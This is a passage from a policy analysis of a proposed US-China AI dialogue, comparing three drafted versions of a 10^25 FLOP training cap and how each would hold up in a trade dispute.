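Talks on job losses or financial stability could still lead to economic drivers. Companies expect to earn money from AI partly because it can replace workers, so an agreement to slow job losses might reduce the revenue that justifies their spending. Talks on financial stability might cover only the danger that automated trading sets off a crash, but if they also covered the huge investments in data centers, negotiators would be discussing investors' expectations.

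The choice of leaders casts more doubt on the claim that the dialogue is narrow. Scott Bessent would lead the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side, and both already handle trade. Bishop wants leaders with the authority to make decisions, which the Geneva delegations lacked. Bishop also considers the Treasury suitable because AI competition involves investment, employment and export controls. The reasons for choosing Bessent therefore include subjects that the dialogue is supposed to leave unresolved.

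If the talks on employment made no progress, the working group on nuclear weapons could continue. But the two leaders would review every group's conclusions together, and could easily trade concessions in one group for concessions in another or cancel the whole session over a new chip rule. Written rules could limit this, for instance by requiring the incident channel to stay open whatever happens to the meetings. Without such rules, the proposal is well suited to bargaining across issues, even though the obligations it imposes are narrow.

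### One cap, written three ways

These designs are easier to compare when they contain the same commitment. Suppose the United States and China agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The number is invented and is ten times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Written alone, the agreement might read:

> Each party will prevent training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP on its territory. It will declare every site with more than 800 H100 equivalents and admit the other party's inspectors. Either party may suspend these duties if the other breaks them.

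A site with 800 H100s would need about a year for a run of that size. A version tied to trade would add a concession:

> As long as inspectors certify every quarter that China has stayed within the cap, the United States will charge a tariff of no more than 10% on the goods in Annex A. If either party stops meeting its obligations, the other may suspend its own after 30 days.

As the first protocol of a framework convention, the cap would come with wider promises:

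> Convention: The parties will take steps to keep AI under human control and share its benefits. Within 18 months, they will begin negotiating a protocol on market access for tested models.
>
> Protocol 1: The cap takes effect once the United States and China have ratified this protocol, and does not depend on any other protocol.

Leading AI companies would probably oppose all three, since each would stop them from training larger models. The other differences are in the table.

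| | Cap alone | Cap tied to tariffs | Cap as a first protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who else would object | China, if chip controls continue; Americans who want to keep the lead | American producers that compete with the imports; opponents of paying for safety | American opponents of global regulation; poorer states that want benefits first |
| What someone must verify | Chips and training runs | The same, plus tariffs, which importers can see | The same at first; later protocols would add more |
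| Legal effect of a trade dispute | None | Either side may end up suspending the cap | None on the cap |
| Likely practical effect | China may obstruct inspections in protest | The cap may collapse within weeks | Talks on market access may stop |

Verification is nearly the same in each case, and easier than under the lower cap that Scher and colleagues propose. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need more than nine months for a banned run, compared with about one month under the lower cap. If the concession were chips instead of tariffs, inspectors would also have to check where the chips went.

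The versions differ much more in a trade dispute. Suppose the United States raises tariffs on the Annex A goods over a steel quarrel. Under the version tied to trade, China could suspend the cap 30 days later. A site with 100,000 H100s could then complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. China would keep the resulting model even if the United States lowered the tariffs the following week.

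A better draft would make the link one-way. A breach of the cap would end the tariff concession, but if the United States broke its tariff promise, China could retaliate only in trade. China would have less protection against a broken promise, so it would probably ask for a larger concession.

The protocol avoids the problem by making the cap independent, but it needs a clause, which the other two drafts already have, that lets a party suspend the cap if the other violates it. Villalobos and Maas point out that duties under a framework convention normally bind each state whatever the others do. But neither power would keep to a cap that its rival was openly breaking.

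China might also distrust the promise of later talks. It would have to limit its training immediately, while the United States could let the negotiations on market access drag on for years. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to ask that the cap expire if no second protocol followed. That clause would again make the cap depend on a trade agreement.
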